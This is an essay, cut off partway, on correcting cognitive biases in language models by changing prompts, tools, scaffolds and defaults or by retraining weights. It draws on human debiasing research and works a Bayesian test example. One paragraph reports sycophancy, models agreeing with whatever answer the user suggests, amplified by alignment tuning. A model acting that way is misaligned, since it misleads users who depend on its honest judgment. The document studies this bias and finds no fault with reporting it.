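# Changing the decision environment instead of the decider to correct biased reasoning in language models

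## What it means to change the environment instead of the decider

Debiasing is the correction of systematic errors in judgment. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers now study it in large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A biased judgment can be corrected in two ways. One is to change the decider, the person or model making the judgment, through teaching or training. The other is to leave the decider alone and change the decision environment, which is everything outside the decider that shapes the judgment, including the available tools, the procedure, the defaults, and the information supplied and its order.

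Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, count any deviation from an objective standard as bias. One such standard is consistency. Someone who prefers $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, but takes $20 today over $25 next week, has reversed their preference only because the dates are closer. Another standard is measured fact, as when a forecaster's sales estimates are too high year after year. Errors have to lean the same way to count as bias, so one wrong answer isn't enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define cognitive bias in language models as systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks whose answer can be computed. Stereotyping, the other common meaning of "bias" in writing about AI, is mostly a separate subject.

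Soll and colleagues illustrate the two strategies with retirement savings. Many people believe that investments grow in a straight line. Someone who believes this and invests $1,000 at 6% interest expects to earn $60 a year and have $3,160 after 36 years, but compounding would give him about $8,150. One remedy is to teach him compound interest or the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the interest rate to estimate how many years money takes to double. At 6% that is 12 years, so 36 years means three doublings and about $8,000. Another remedy is to show him a graph of how his wealth would grow under different contributions. He can read the right answer off the graph, but he may still be unable to work it out without one.

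Changing the environment can mean prompting better thinking or fitting the environment to the bias. The graph prompts better thinking, since the saver still has to weigh what he sees, and different savers may rightly reach different conclusions. Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, is fitted to the bias. Employees agree now to raise their contributions, but only out of future pay rises. Their current spending never drops, so loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, doesn't lead them to refuse. The plan works without anybody understanding compound interest any better, and it moves everyone who joins toward saving more.

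Soll and colleagues also exclude from debiasing the case of telling people about an option they had never heard of. This may improve their decision, but they may already have been doing the best they could with the facts they had. Supplying a fact counts as debiasing only if the person could easily have obtained it and tends to neglect it.

### A worked example: the positive test

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the condition?

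Take 10,000 people. Of the 100 who are ill, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 891 also test positive. That makes 981 positive results, of which 90 come from ill people. In probabilities, following Bayes' rule:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891) ≈ 0.092

The answer is about 9.2%. Many people's intuition is nearer 90%, which is instead how often ill people test positive. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case.

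Bayes' rule in its odds form makes the mistake easier to see. A positive result is ten times as likely from an ill person as from a healthy one (0.90 against 0.09), so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is 9.2% again, far below the intuitive answer. If the patient had started at even odds, the same result would have raised them to 10 to 1, or 91%, and the intuitive answer would have been roughly right.

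A hospital worried about doctors who say 90% could try to change the doctors by teaching them Bayes' rule, or it could change the environment in which they decide. It could print test results as head counts, as in the calculation above, because frequencies are often easier to reason with than percentages. It could give the doctors a calculator with three labelled boxes. Or it could order a second test after every positive result, so that nobody starts treatment because a doctor misjudged the first one.

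### What there is to change in a language model

A language model is a network of numerical parameters, usually billions of them, called weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers first pretrain the network, adjusting the weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training favours the kind they preferred. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The network with its trained weights is the decider, the counterpart of the doctor, and a weight-level fix is any correction made by training it further.

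Everything else belongs to the environment. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions or documents, in any order. Retrieval means fetching documents or data, such as a table of disease rates, and adding them to the prompt. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, such as an expression for a calculator. Surrounding software runs the request and returns the result to the model. External computation means that a tool, such as a calculator, program or logic solver, carries out the step that determines the answer. The model still has to translate the problem from words into the numbers, code or formulas that the tool accepts. This is called the encoding step, and the tool does not correct mistakes made in it.

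A scaffold is a fixed procedure around the model that sets which steps it takes, in which order, and how the software combines its outputs. A scaffold for medical questions might require the model to give the prevalence first, then the test's two error rates, and then send all three to a calculator. It might also contain a default, an option that takes effect if the decider does nothing, such as sending every probability question to the calculator unless the model overrides this. The model's unaided bias is the bias it shows when it answers the question about the positive test without a scaffold.

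### Two questions for sorting interventions

We can classify an intervention by asking what it changed and who, or what, carries out the step that determines the answer. In the diagnostic example, this lets us sort the clearer cases as follows.

| Correction | What it changes | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solved problems of this kind | The weights | The model |
| Restating the percentages as head counts | The prompt | The model |
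| Fetching the prevalence from a database | The information supplied | The model, unless a tool follows |
| A calculator with three labelled inputs | The tools | The calculator, after the model's encoding step |
| A second test after every positive result | The procedure | Nothing: the next step no longer depends on the estimate |

The head counts and the calculator both change the environment, but a model that reads head counts still has to reason its way to 9.2%, while a model with the calculator only has to enter the right three numbers. Some other interventions are harder to classify.

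**An instruction to "consider the opposite".** Soll and colleagues list this under changing the person, because a person learns the habit and takes it along to the next decision. For a language model the instruction is a sentence in the prompt. Delete the sentence and the model is exactly what it was. The model does all the reasoning, so the instruction resembles the savings graph: a change of environment meant to prompt better thinking. (Training the same habit into the weights would be a weight-level fix.)

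Instructions of this general kind have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts made three models from 2024 much less prone to choose an answer by its position in a list. But on anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and similar judgment biases, accuracy was 4.4 points lower than in the comparison condition. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) got a modest improvement by telling models to act as rational investors, and none from versions that added further useful information. A more specific instruction did better in Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Telling models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though five are too few to rule out chance (p = .057).

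When a model writes out its reasoning step by step, each line becomes part of the input for the next. Requesting these steps in the prompt changes the model's environment, whereas training the model to reason at length before it answers, as developers have done with current "reasoning" models, changes its weights. In both cases, the model determines the answer without help from an outside agent.

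Explicit reasoning seems to help more when the problem has a calculation in it. In a small pilot in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), GPT-4o-mini missed the Bayesian answer to problems told as stories by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Asking it to work out the update explicitly cut that to 6.4. Kraishan tested seven models on managerial judgment calls, with 12,350 queries, and found no reliable drop in bias as models reasoned longer. But the models sometimes reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments) whatever ceiling Kraishan requested, so this is a weak test of very long reasoning.

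When a model writes its own code, an interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still chooses the formula. A model that overlooks the prevalence of the condition may write 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.09). The interpreter will correctly compute 0.909, but the formula is wrong for the problem. Running the code therefore helps when the arithmetic is the hard part. When the hard part is noticing that the prevalence matters, self-written code is closer to step-by-step reasoning than to a calculator whose formula somebody else has checked.

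Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. Huang and colleagues ran pairs of prompts through two models. One prompt in each pair encouraged trust in a mental shortcut, and the other encouraged doubt. They used the differences in activations to find a direction associated with the bias. Shifting the activations along that direction at run time reduced the share of biased responses by 26 to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B performed almost as well as before on other tasks, but Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 19 points when the steering targeted judgment biases. Steering resembles an environmental aid because it leaves the weights unchanged and the bias returns once it stops. But it acts inside the network, which still produces the answer, so it is best classed as a temporary change to the decider.

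**Training a model to use tools** changes both the model and its environment. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model calls a calculator at the right moment, and the calculator supplies the number. Switching the calculator off shows how much of the correction is in the weights. If the model goes back to 90%, the training taught it when to call the calculator but left its unaided bias unchanged.

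Reviewers of the human research do not all agree on which methods change the person and which change the environment. Soll and colleagues put formal models, such as an equation that scores applicants from their grades and test results, under changing the person, because people can learn to use them. They put checklists under changing the environment, as part of an organisation's routines, but concede that a checklist would fit several of their categories. By the two questions above, the equation is external computation, because it replaces the admissions officer's judgment rather than improving it. One reviewer can therefore count a formal model's success as evidence for changing the decider while another counts it as evidence for changing the environment, even if they agree on what happened.

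### Which biases current models still show

Current models barely err on the textbook version of the diagnostic problem. Jhang wrote new scenarios very close to the example above, including one set with 1% prevalence, 90% detection and 10% false alarms, where the right answer is 8.33%. Jhang tested six configurations without tools, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All six came so close to the Bayesian answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for lack of errors to explain.

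Weaker models made the errors again when the same kind of numbers were buried in a story. GPT-4o-mini was off by 10.9 points on average, and the small open model Qwen3-8B by 29.9. That pilot had only four problems per condition and included no frontier model, so it provides little evidence about how the strongest systems handle a messy case history. But it suggests that a model that has mastered the formula can still neglect base rates in the encoding step.

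Anchoring is more persistent, at least when the model has no relevant fact to recall. Of the six biases Kraishan tested, it was the only one to appear in the human direction, and the effect was large. On Jhang's factual questions, anchoring varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means that a random number has no influence and 1 means that estimates move in full proportion to it, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b 0.04, and gpt-6.1-sol and Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. These results are compatible with Kraishan's because a model that knows a river's length can ignore a random number, whereas Kraishan used questions with no factual answer, such as what share of a budget a fictional manager should allocate.

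Four of the other biases Kraishan tested, including framing and loss aversion, leaned the opposite way from the human pattern in all seven models, but with only five problems per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. A reversed effect is still a bias under the definition above, because an irrelevant feature of the question changes the answer. Anyone who borrows a remedy from the human literature should first check the direction of the model's bias, since a correction designed for the human error could push a model with the reverse bias further from the standard.

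Some of the remaining bias depends on how the questions are presented. A combination of two events can never be likelier than either event alone. In Jhang's data, four configurations of commercial models rated combinations 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the less likely event, when they received each question in a separate query instead of all together. This effect was detectable but small, since Jhang had set five points as the smallest difference worth caring about. A default described as randomly chosen had no confirmed influence on judgments, but an adviser's recommendation had considerable influence.

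Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and offer a rough rule for which errors fade as models improve. Larger models did better on questions about beliefs, where statistics supplies the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while its predecessor answered only two that way. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger models gave more human-like answers that violate expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. A forecasting task also measured extrapolation bias, which is giving recent values too much weight when forecasting the next one. For example, if a series moves halfway back to its average of zero at each step, the best forecast after a value of 10 is 5, but a forecaster who expects too much persistence might say 8. The smaller models, which in the paper's classification include GPT-4o, made this error,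 while their larger counterparts forecast close to the true pattern. All of these models are now old, and Jhang's near-perfect base-rate results fit the trend for beliefs.

### Where the biases come from

Where a bias originates affects how hard it is to fix in the model's weights, because developers can repeat fine-tuning far more cheaply than pretraining. The most direct experiment on this is by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping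 by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that outside developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

Those separations are weak in absolute terms, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers several differences at once. In the same paper, both pretrained models scored almost zero on one measure of belief bias, also called the content effect (letting a conclusion's believability sway the judgment of whether it follows logically). The bias appeared only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a latent tendency that fine-tuning then brings out. Their clustering results are consistent with this explanation, but they assumed the latent tendency in their causal model and did not measure it.

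Later work suggests that different biases emerge at different stages of training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training stages and counted how often it kept giving one favourite answer to an open choice, such as naming a random butterfly. Favourites that survived a rewording of the question were mostly present after pretraining, rising only from 9.8% of cases then to 12.6% by the end of training. Favourites tied to one wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Repeatedly naming the monarch butterfly is not a reasoning error, so the parallel with base-rate neglect is loose.

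For biases that depend on a cue in the prompt, such as agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests, the evidence points to the later stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow such cues, and that tuning amplifies the corresponding internal direction three- to fivefold. This result comes from a single line of models. Human feedback is one plausible cause. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), when the people who compare answers have biased preferences, the bias enters the training signal, and the finished model can reproduce or amplify it. Bini and colleagues conjecture that the same process explains why larger models choose between gambles more like humans do, but they did not test this.

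## What research on people shows about decision aids, defaults and training

Most of the argument for changing the environment comes from research on people. Its slogan is the title of Klayman and Brown's 1993 paper on diagnosis, *Debias the Environment Instead of the Judge*. People's everyday reasoning works well when information is presented in some forms and badly when the same information is presented in others, so Klayman and Brown proposed changing the form to suit how people already reason.

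*Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis* (McKenzie, 1998) describes an experiment in which participants studied labelled profiles of patients with two illnesses, either in parallel or separately, and then diagnosed patients whose profiles had no label. If 60% of patients with the first illness cough and 90% of patients with the second do, a cough is typical of the first illness but is still evidence against it. If the illnesses are equally common, the probability that a coughing patient has the first one is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 40%.

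Klayman and Brown proposed that both groups diagnose by the same simple rule. They score each symptom for each illness and pick the illness with the higher total. People who studied the illnesses separately remember coughing as typical of both, so it adds a point to each total and doesn't affect the diagnosis. Those who studied them in parallel remember it as a sign of the second illness, so it adds a point to that total and subtracts one from the first. They correctly count coughing as evidence for the second illness, although their reasoning is no better than the other group's.

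McKenzie ran four experiments with invented illnesses. People who had learned to tell the illnesses apart tended to consider both when they asked for more information, stated their confidence or made a diagnosis. People who had learned each illness on its own tended to neglect the alternative, but less so when McKenzie changed how he asked about their confidence.

Changing the question at the moment of judgment clearly changes the environment. Klayman and Brown's manipulation is harder to classify, because they changed the teaching material and participants remembered what they had learned from it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning on contrasted examples, which changes the model's weights. Despite what the paper's title suggests, their experiment is therefore weak support for leaving the weights unchanged.

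### Why teaching people is hard

Soll and colleagues argue that people can debias themselves only if they know the right rule, recognise when it applies, and are motivated to use it. The doctor with the positive test can fail to meet any of these conditions. He may never have learned Bayes' rule. He may remember it from a statistics course but not see that it applies to his patient. Or he may see that it applies but go with his first impression anyway because other patients are waiting.

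The usual obstacle to applying training seems to be recognizing when it is relevant. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. But *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which forecasters were overconfident about general knowledge. It also cites physicians who, like untrained patients, changed their preference between the same treatments depending on whether the researchers described survival or mortality. Students can learn a statistical principle in the laboratory and apply it to new subjects, but Soll and colleagues report that this ability tends to fade within weeks.

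Pessimists about training argue that it teaches people to correct a bias when something reminds them of it, but that everyday decisions come without reminders. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, trace this view to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They cite Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) for the related view that training helps, at best, within one domain.

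Paying people to be accurate works when their errors come from laziness or temptation. But when people are using the wrong method, money can lead them to "think harder but not smarter", a phrase Soll and colleagues take from Larrick's 2004 review of debiasing.

Some of these obstacles look different for a language model. Frontier models have clearly learned Bayes' rule, as Jhang's results showed, but they may still fail to recognise that it applies to a messy story. Motivation has no obvious counterpart, although a model may stop reasoning early. The effects of training fade in people, which is a good reason to prefer a checklist for surgeons, but this is no reason to avoid fine-tuning a model, because its weights stay fixed until somebody trains it again.

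### Formulas and checklists

Environmental aids have their longest record of success in replacing expert judgment with a formula. The usual kind is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For university applicants it might be:

score = w₁ × grades + w₂ × test result + w₃ × references

An analyst can build a model using the weights that best predicted how past students did. Soll and colleagues cite a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that such models outperform experts in a wide range of settings. These include parole decisions, personnel evaluation and clinical psychological testing, according to Morewedge and colleagues. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts often did as well as the formula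 but did substantially better in only a few studies.

Dawes found in 1979 that even models with equal weights, which need no past data, outperform experts. More surprisingly, so do models fitted to the expert's own ratings instead of to outcomes. An expert's rating is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random error, which might come from mood or from the previous applicant. The fitted formula keeps the weights and drops the error.

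A formula fitted to an expert's judgments also keeps the expert's bias. If a baseball scout gives too much weight to recent performance, a formula fitted to his ratings will do so for every player. Some of the success of formulas therefore comes from consistency and not from correcting systematic error. Comparisons of overall accuracy don't separate the two, which matters to anyone who cites the record of formulas as evidence about debiasing.

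Formulas also depend on the inputs people give them. The Apgar test of a newborn's health adds up ratings, but a person has to look at the baby and supply each one, which is the human version of the encoding step. If the designer left out an important input, the sum will be wrong however carefully people rate the rest. A formula can also stop applying when circumstances change, and Soll and colleagues count recognizing this among the greatest challenges of using one.

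Leaving that decision to the user also has a drawback, since people tend to override formulas that are more accurate than they are. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), participants offered a reward for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own knowledge, and they did worse than participants with no reward. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In later work, the same researchers made people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm by letting them adjust its forecasts slightly.

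A checklist guards against missed steps while leaving the judgment with the person. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported the best-known trial in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

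Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had started to require public reporting of checklist use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, they report that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and that complications hardly changed.

Both studies compared periods before and after the change, without random assignment, so other improvements in the eight hospitals may have inflated the first result. Ontario's death rate also started lower. Another explanation is that surgical teams took the checklist seriously in the first study and merely ticked the boxes in the second. If so, this change to the environment still depended on people wanting to use it properly.

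### Defaults and other nudges

A default needs much less from the person. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out, so nobody had to fill in a form to join. Soll and colleagues cite the study as showing that enrolment rose by up to 37 percentage points.

Defaults seem to work in several ways. People put off changing a default, they feel giving it up as a loss, and they may read it as advice from whoever set it. Having several causes makes the effect robust in people, but only some of these causes could apply to a language model. A model presumably doesn't procrastinate, though it might still take a default as a recommendation, and recommendations did sway the models that Jhang tested. A default that software applies without the model's input doesn't depend on any of these causes.

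A default may not always be the best way to get people into a savings plan. In another study that Soll and colleagues cite, requiring new employees to choose, with no default either way, raised enrolment by 28 points over an opt-in scheme. This figure and the one for defaults come from separate studies, so comparing them may reveal little about which method works better. But a required choice lets people who shouldn't join say so at once.

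Some of the most quoted evidence on defaults is weaker than it looks. Soll and colleagues report that organ donation rates are about 90 percentage points higher in countries where people are donors unless they opt out. Morewedge and colleagues cite the same 2003 paper for a difference of "at least 58%". Either difference would be very large, but the comparison is between countries, and other differences between them may explain part of it.

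Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. Nudges change how a choice is presented without removing any options or significantly altering the incentives. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined results from more than 200 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Interventions that changed the structure of the decision, as defaults do, had larger effects than those that only supplied information.

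The original analysis found signs that journals had published the successes and left out the failures. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a correction for this, and the average effect fell to d = 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The effects varied a great deal, so some kinds of nudge may still work well, but an average over defaults, reminders and calorie labels was probably never useful.

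In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided selective publication by obtaining the complete records, including failed trials, of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points for comparable trials in academic journals. They attribute most of the gap to selective publication. The results are a reason not to assume that any sensible change to the environment will have a large effect, but they don't overturn the evidence on automatic enrolment, because the nudge units mostly used letters, emails and similar messages.

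### Training that lasted

The case for training people instead is partly one of principle. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes nudges from "boosts", which build a person's own competence, for example by teaching people to turn percentages into head counts. A boost should keep working after the teaching ends and in settings that no one has designed. It also needs the person's cooperation, which makes it harder to use for manipulation.

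Morewedge and colleagues tested whether one session could be enough. In each of two experiments they randomly assigned about 240 adults to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for about half an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking and reading evidence so that it supports what one already believes), seeing oneself as less biased than others, and blaming people's character for behaviour that their situation explains. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does. The game also made players commit the biases and told them how they had done. Bias scores fell by these amounts from the level before training:

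| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

There was no untrained group, so practice with the questionnaires may account for part of each drop in bias. The difference between the game and the video is firmer evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. In the first experiment, the video was better at teaching people to recognise biases and tell them apart. Scores on that test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video and from 36 to 59 with the game. Yet the game reduced bias more than twice as much, so learning to name biases evidently isn't the main way training reduces them. Practice with personal feedback is a likely explanation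 for the game's advantage, although the game was also longer and taught extra rules of logic and statistics.

The training also reduced forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered, and the reduction was still d = 0.65 after eight weeks. But the participants were answering questionnaires for the same researchers, and the purpose of the questionnaires was fairly obvious.

Sellier and colleagues removed that cue. They offered the first game to business students at HEC Paris, and separately had the students' regular teachers assign a business case, with nothing to connect the two. Each student had to decide whether a motor-racing team should start a race. The story favours racing. The data show that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold, but only to someone who compares two charts with different scales, one of races with engine failures and one of races without. (The case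 copies the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.)

Among students who hadn't yet played the training game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the worse option. Among those who had played it, 58.8% did, a relative drop of about 19%. The effect was about as strong in students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier as in those who had trained within 11 days, though the groups were small.

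Students chose their own training dates, so more capable students may have trained earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. In a separate comparison, they included only students who had trained within three days before or after the case, since these students should be much alike. Among them, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, against 72.7% of those not yet trained. The direction of the result is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain, and a classroom case differs from a decision with consequences.

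More than half of the trained students still got it wrong. A designer could probably have done better by putting all the races on one chart, although Sellier and colleagues didn't test this. But the designer would have needed to know already that temperature was the issue, and anyone who knew that could have cancelled the race without a chart. The training was less reliable, but it could help with a problem nobody had spotted in advance, which I think is the main advantage of training people.

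A longer course can do more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 113 students through a semester of critical thinking and compared them with 284 students in other philosophy courses. The course trained students to recognize when a rule applied. They first committed to the rule on an easy case, such as leaving a failing relationship despite the effort already put into it. For the rest of the semester, they worked through cases where the same rule was harder to spot, mixed with cases for other rules, and the teacher reminded them of their commitment whenever they missed it.

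The students rated how strongly some facts supported a faulty conclusion, on a scale from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). On sunk costs, the error of letting money already lost affect a decision, the trained students' average fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the untrained students' average stayed at about 5.5. Three other biases fell by large amounts. The gambler's fallacy didn't, but few students had committed it before the training. Sixteen months later, on new questions, the trained students still did better on all four biases that had fallen, though they had lost some of their gains on causation and regression to the mean.

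Only 28 trained students answered that last survey, which had one question per bias, and the students had chosen their own courses. The questions also had the same format as those in the earlier tests. So the class produced a lasting skill at answering questions of that kind, but its effect on decisions outside the university is unknown.

Broader reviews report more modest results. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) screened 52 studies and found only 12 that adequately tested whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks. Only one tested transfer to different tasks. According to Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*, a later review in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 54 randomised trials involving nearly 11,000 students and found a small but significant improvement. The researchers told the University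 of Queensland (2025) that training on a range of biases helped most.

### Whether reviewers favour the environment

The reviews don't establish the common claim that changing the environment works better than training. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, collected 100 experiments, of which 32 tested ways to change the decision maker's thinking, 62 tested changes to the environment and 6 tested both. None compared the two approaches directly. Each approach had reduced biases of every type in the collection.

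The environmental experiments averaged 2,254 participants, compared with 232 in the others, and more of them took place in the field (35% compared with 16%). This is a reason to trust the environmental experiments more as a guide to practice, but it doesn't show that they had larger effects on the same problem. Small laboratory studies also often exaggerate effects, so comparing published averages could mislead in either direction.

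Fasolo and colleagues also left out complex decision-support systems, because organisations may struggle to adopt them. These systems would be among the most relevant cases for language models. Like Soll and colleagues, they count an instruction to consider the opposite as a change to the decision maker. Their totals would be different if they had sorted the experiments by what a model's developer has to change.

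### Six considerations for choosing a method

Soll and colleagues don't rank the two approaches either. They offer six considerations, some of which favour changing the person.

Soll and colleagues put effectiveness first, and they mean effectiveness in the particular setting. They describe an experiment with patients who were overdue for a colonoscopy. Some received a letter with an appointment that they would have to ring to change. Others received a reminder and a suggestion to ring and arrange one. In the group given appointments, 63% had the procedure, against 85% of the group given the reminder, so defaults are not always stronger. Soll and colleagues suspect that people resented having an unpleasant appointment made for them. A language model presumably has no such resentment, but changes to its decision environment need testing on the actual task just as much.

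Decision readiness means being in a fit state to think. Tired, hungry, distracted or untrained people may not use a strategy they have learned, so it can be better to arrange things so that their state matters less. American law, for example, gives people three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. Decision readiness is the consideration that depends most on human weakness, since a model doesn't get hungry and its weights don't change from one query to the next. Distraction does have a rough counterpart, because irrelevant detail in a prompt can cause a model to make mistakes, but the remedy is to remove that detail.

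Whoever arranges a decision environment can misjudge what people want or have a hidden agenda. The less competent or benevolent the designer seems, the stronger the case for changing the person instead, because an educated person can resist a bad designer. This argument is weaker for language models. The company that writes a model's scaffold often trains its weights too, and a developer with a mistaken idea of the right answer can put the mistake in either place. An outside designer's mistake in a prompt or a calculator may be easier to find than a mistake in the weights.

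Heterogeneity is variation in what people want or in which way they err. A default pushes everyone toward the same outcome, which harms those it doesn't suit. Training can cause harm too, since asking people why they might be wrong reduces overconfidence but worsens underconfidence. The more people differ, the more Soll and colleagues favour methods that improve the process of deciding without predetermining the result. These problems don't depend on fatigue or forgetting, and they apply to language models too, as the reversed framing effect in Kraishan's tests shows. However, copies of a single model share the same weights, so there is less variation to worry about once somebody has measured that model.

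How often a decision recurs helps determine whether a decision aid or training suits it better. A university that admits students every year uses the same inputs to reach the same kind of answer each time, so a formula or checklist is worth building. A general habit of looking for alternatives and contrary evidence will help someone deciding whether to leave a job for a degree more than a formula would. The same reasoning applies to a language model. It may answer thousands of similar insurance questions, which external aids suit, but when it gets a question its developers never imagined, it has to rely on its training unless a general-purpose tool happens to fit.

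The last consideration is complexity. Even highly educated people have difficulty finding the best plan among dozens of health insurance plans, and some give up and don't choose. Because each person makes this choice rarely but many people face it, Soll and colleagues favour help from the environment, such as preselecting a plan based on the person's circumstances while keeping the full range available. This helps people partly because so many options overwhelm them, but a model that can read every plan in full may not need a shorter list. Comparing the plans also takes a lot of calculation, which is an equally good reason to give the job to a program when the decider is a model.

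## Handing the calculation to a calculator or to code

The best argument for using a calculator is that it receives only three numbers, without the story around them. It applies Bayes' rule in the same way whether the numbers came from a textbook exercise or from four pages of notes about a frightened patient. A language model reads the story too, and in Jhang's pilot the weaker models made large errors when the numbers came in a story.

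Developers can also write the software around a model so that every probability shown to the user comes from the calculator, whereas a doctor has to remember to use one. They can test the calculator once, keep it when a new model replaces the old one, and log every number the model enters. An error in the log, such as a prevalence of 50% for a rare disease, is easier to spot than a slip in a page of reasoning.

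But the calculator does only the arithmetic, and the model still does everything before and after it.

### One tool call in four steps

In the diagnostic test, a model with a calculator has to recognise that the question calls for the tool and encode the problem as numbers. Software then does the calculation, and the model has to accept the result.

A calculator can help only after the model recognizes a probability problem. This is easy when the question reads like an exam, but a real user may only write that her test came back positive and ask how worried she should be.

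In the encoding step the model should enter 0.01 for the prevalence, 0.90 for the detection rate and 0.09 for the false-alarm rate. If it overlooks the prevalence and enters 0.5, as though illness and health were equally likely, the calculator works as it should and returns about 91%, so the bias passes straight through the tool. Other slips do less damage or err in the other direction. Entering a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 9% gives 8.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. A model that enters 91%, because it confused the false-alarm rate with the share of healthy people who test negative, gets an answer of 1%. (Logic solvers have the same weak point, since they check only the formulas they receive.)

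The form of the tool affects how easily the model can omit the prevalence. When the model writes its own code, it can leave the prevalence out and the program will still run. A calculator with three required boxes won't run until the model fills all three. The model may still enter 0.5, but that number will then be in the log.

Execution rarely goes wrong for a formula this simple, though it can for other tasks. The model can still err in deciding whether to accept the result. It may dismiss a correct 9.2% as implausibly low and answer 90% anyway, or pass on an incorrect 91% without checking whether it entered the right numbers. A biased model is less likely to question the wrong result than the correct one, because the wrong result agrees with the intuition that produced it.

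### How the steps combine

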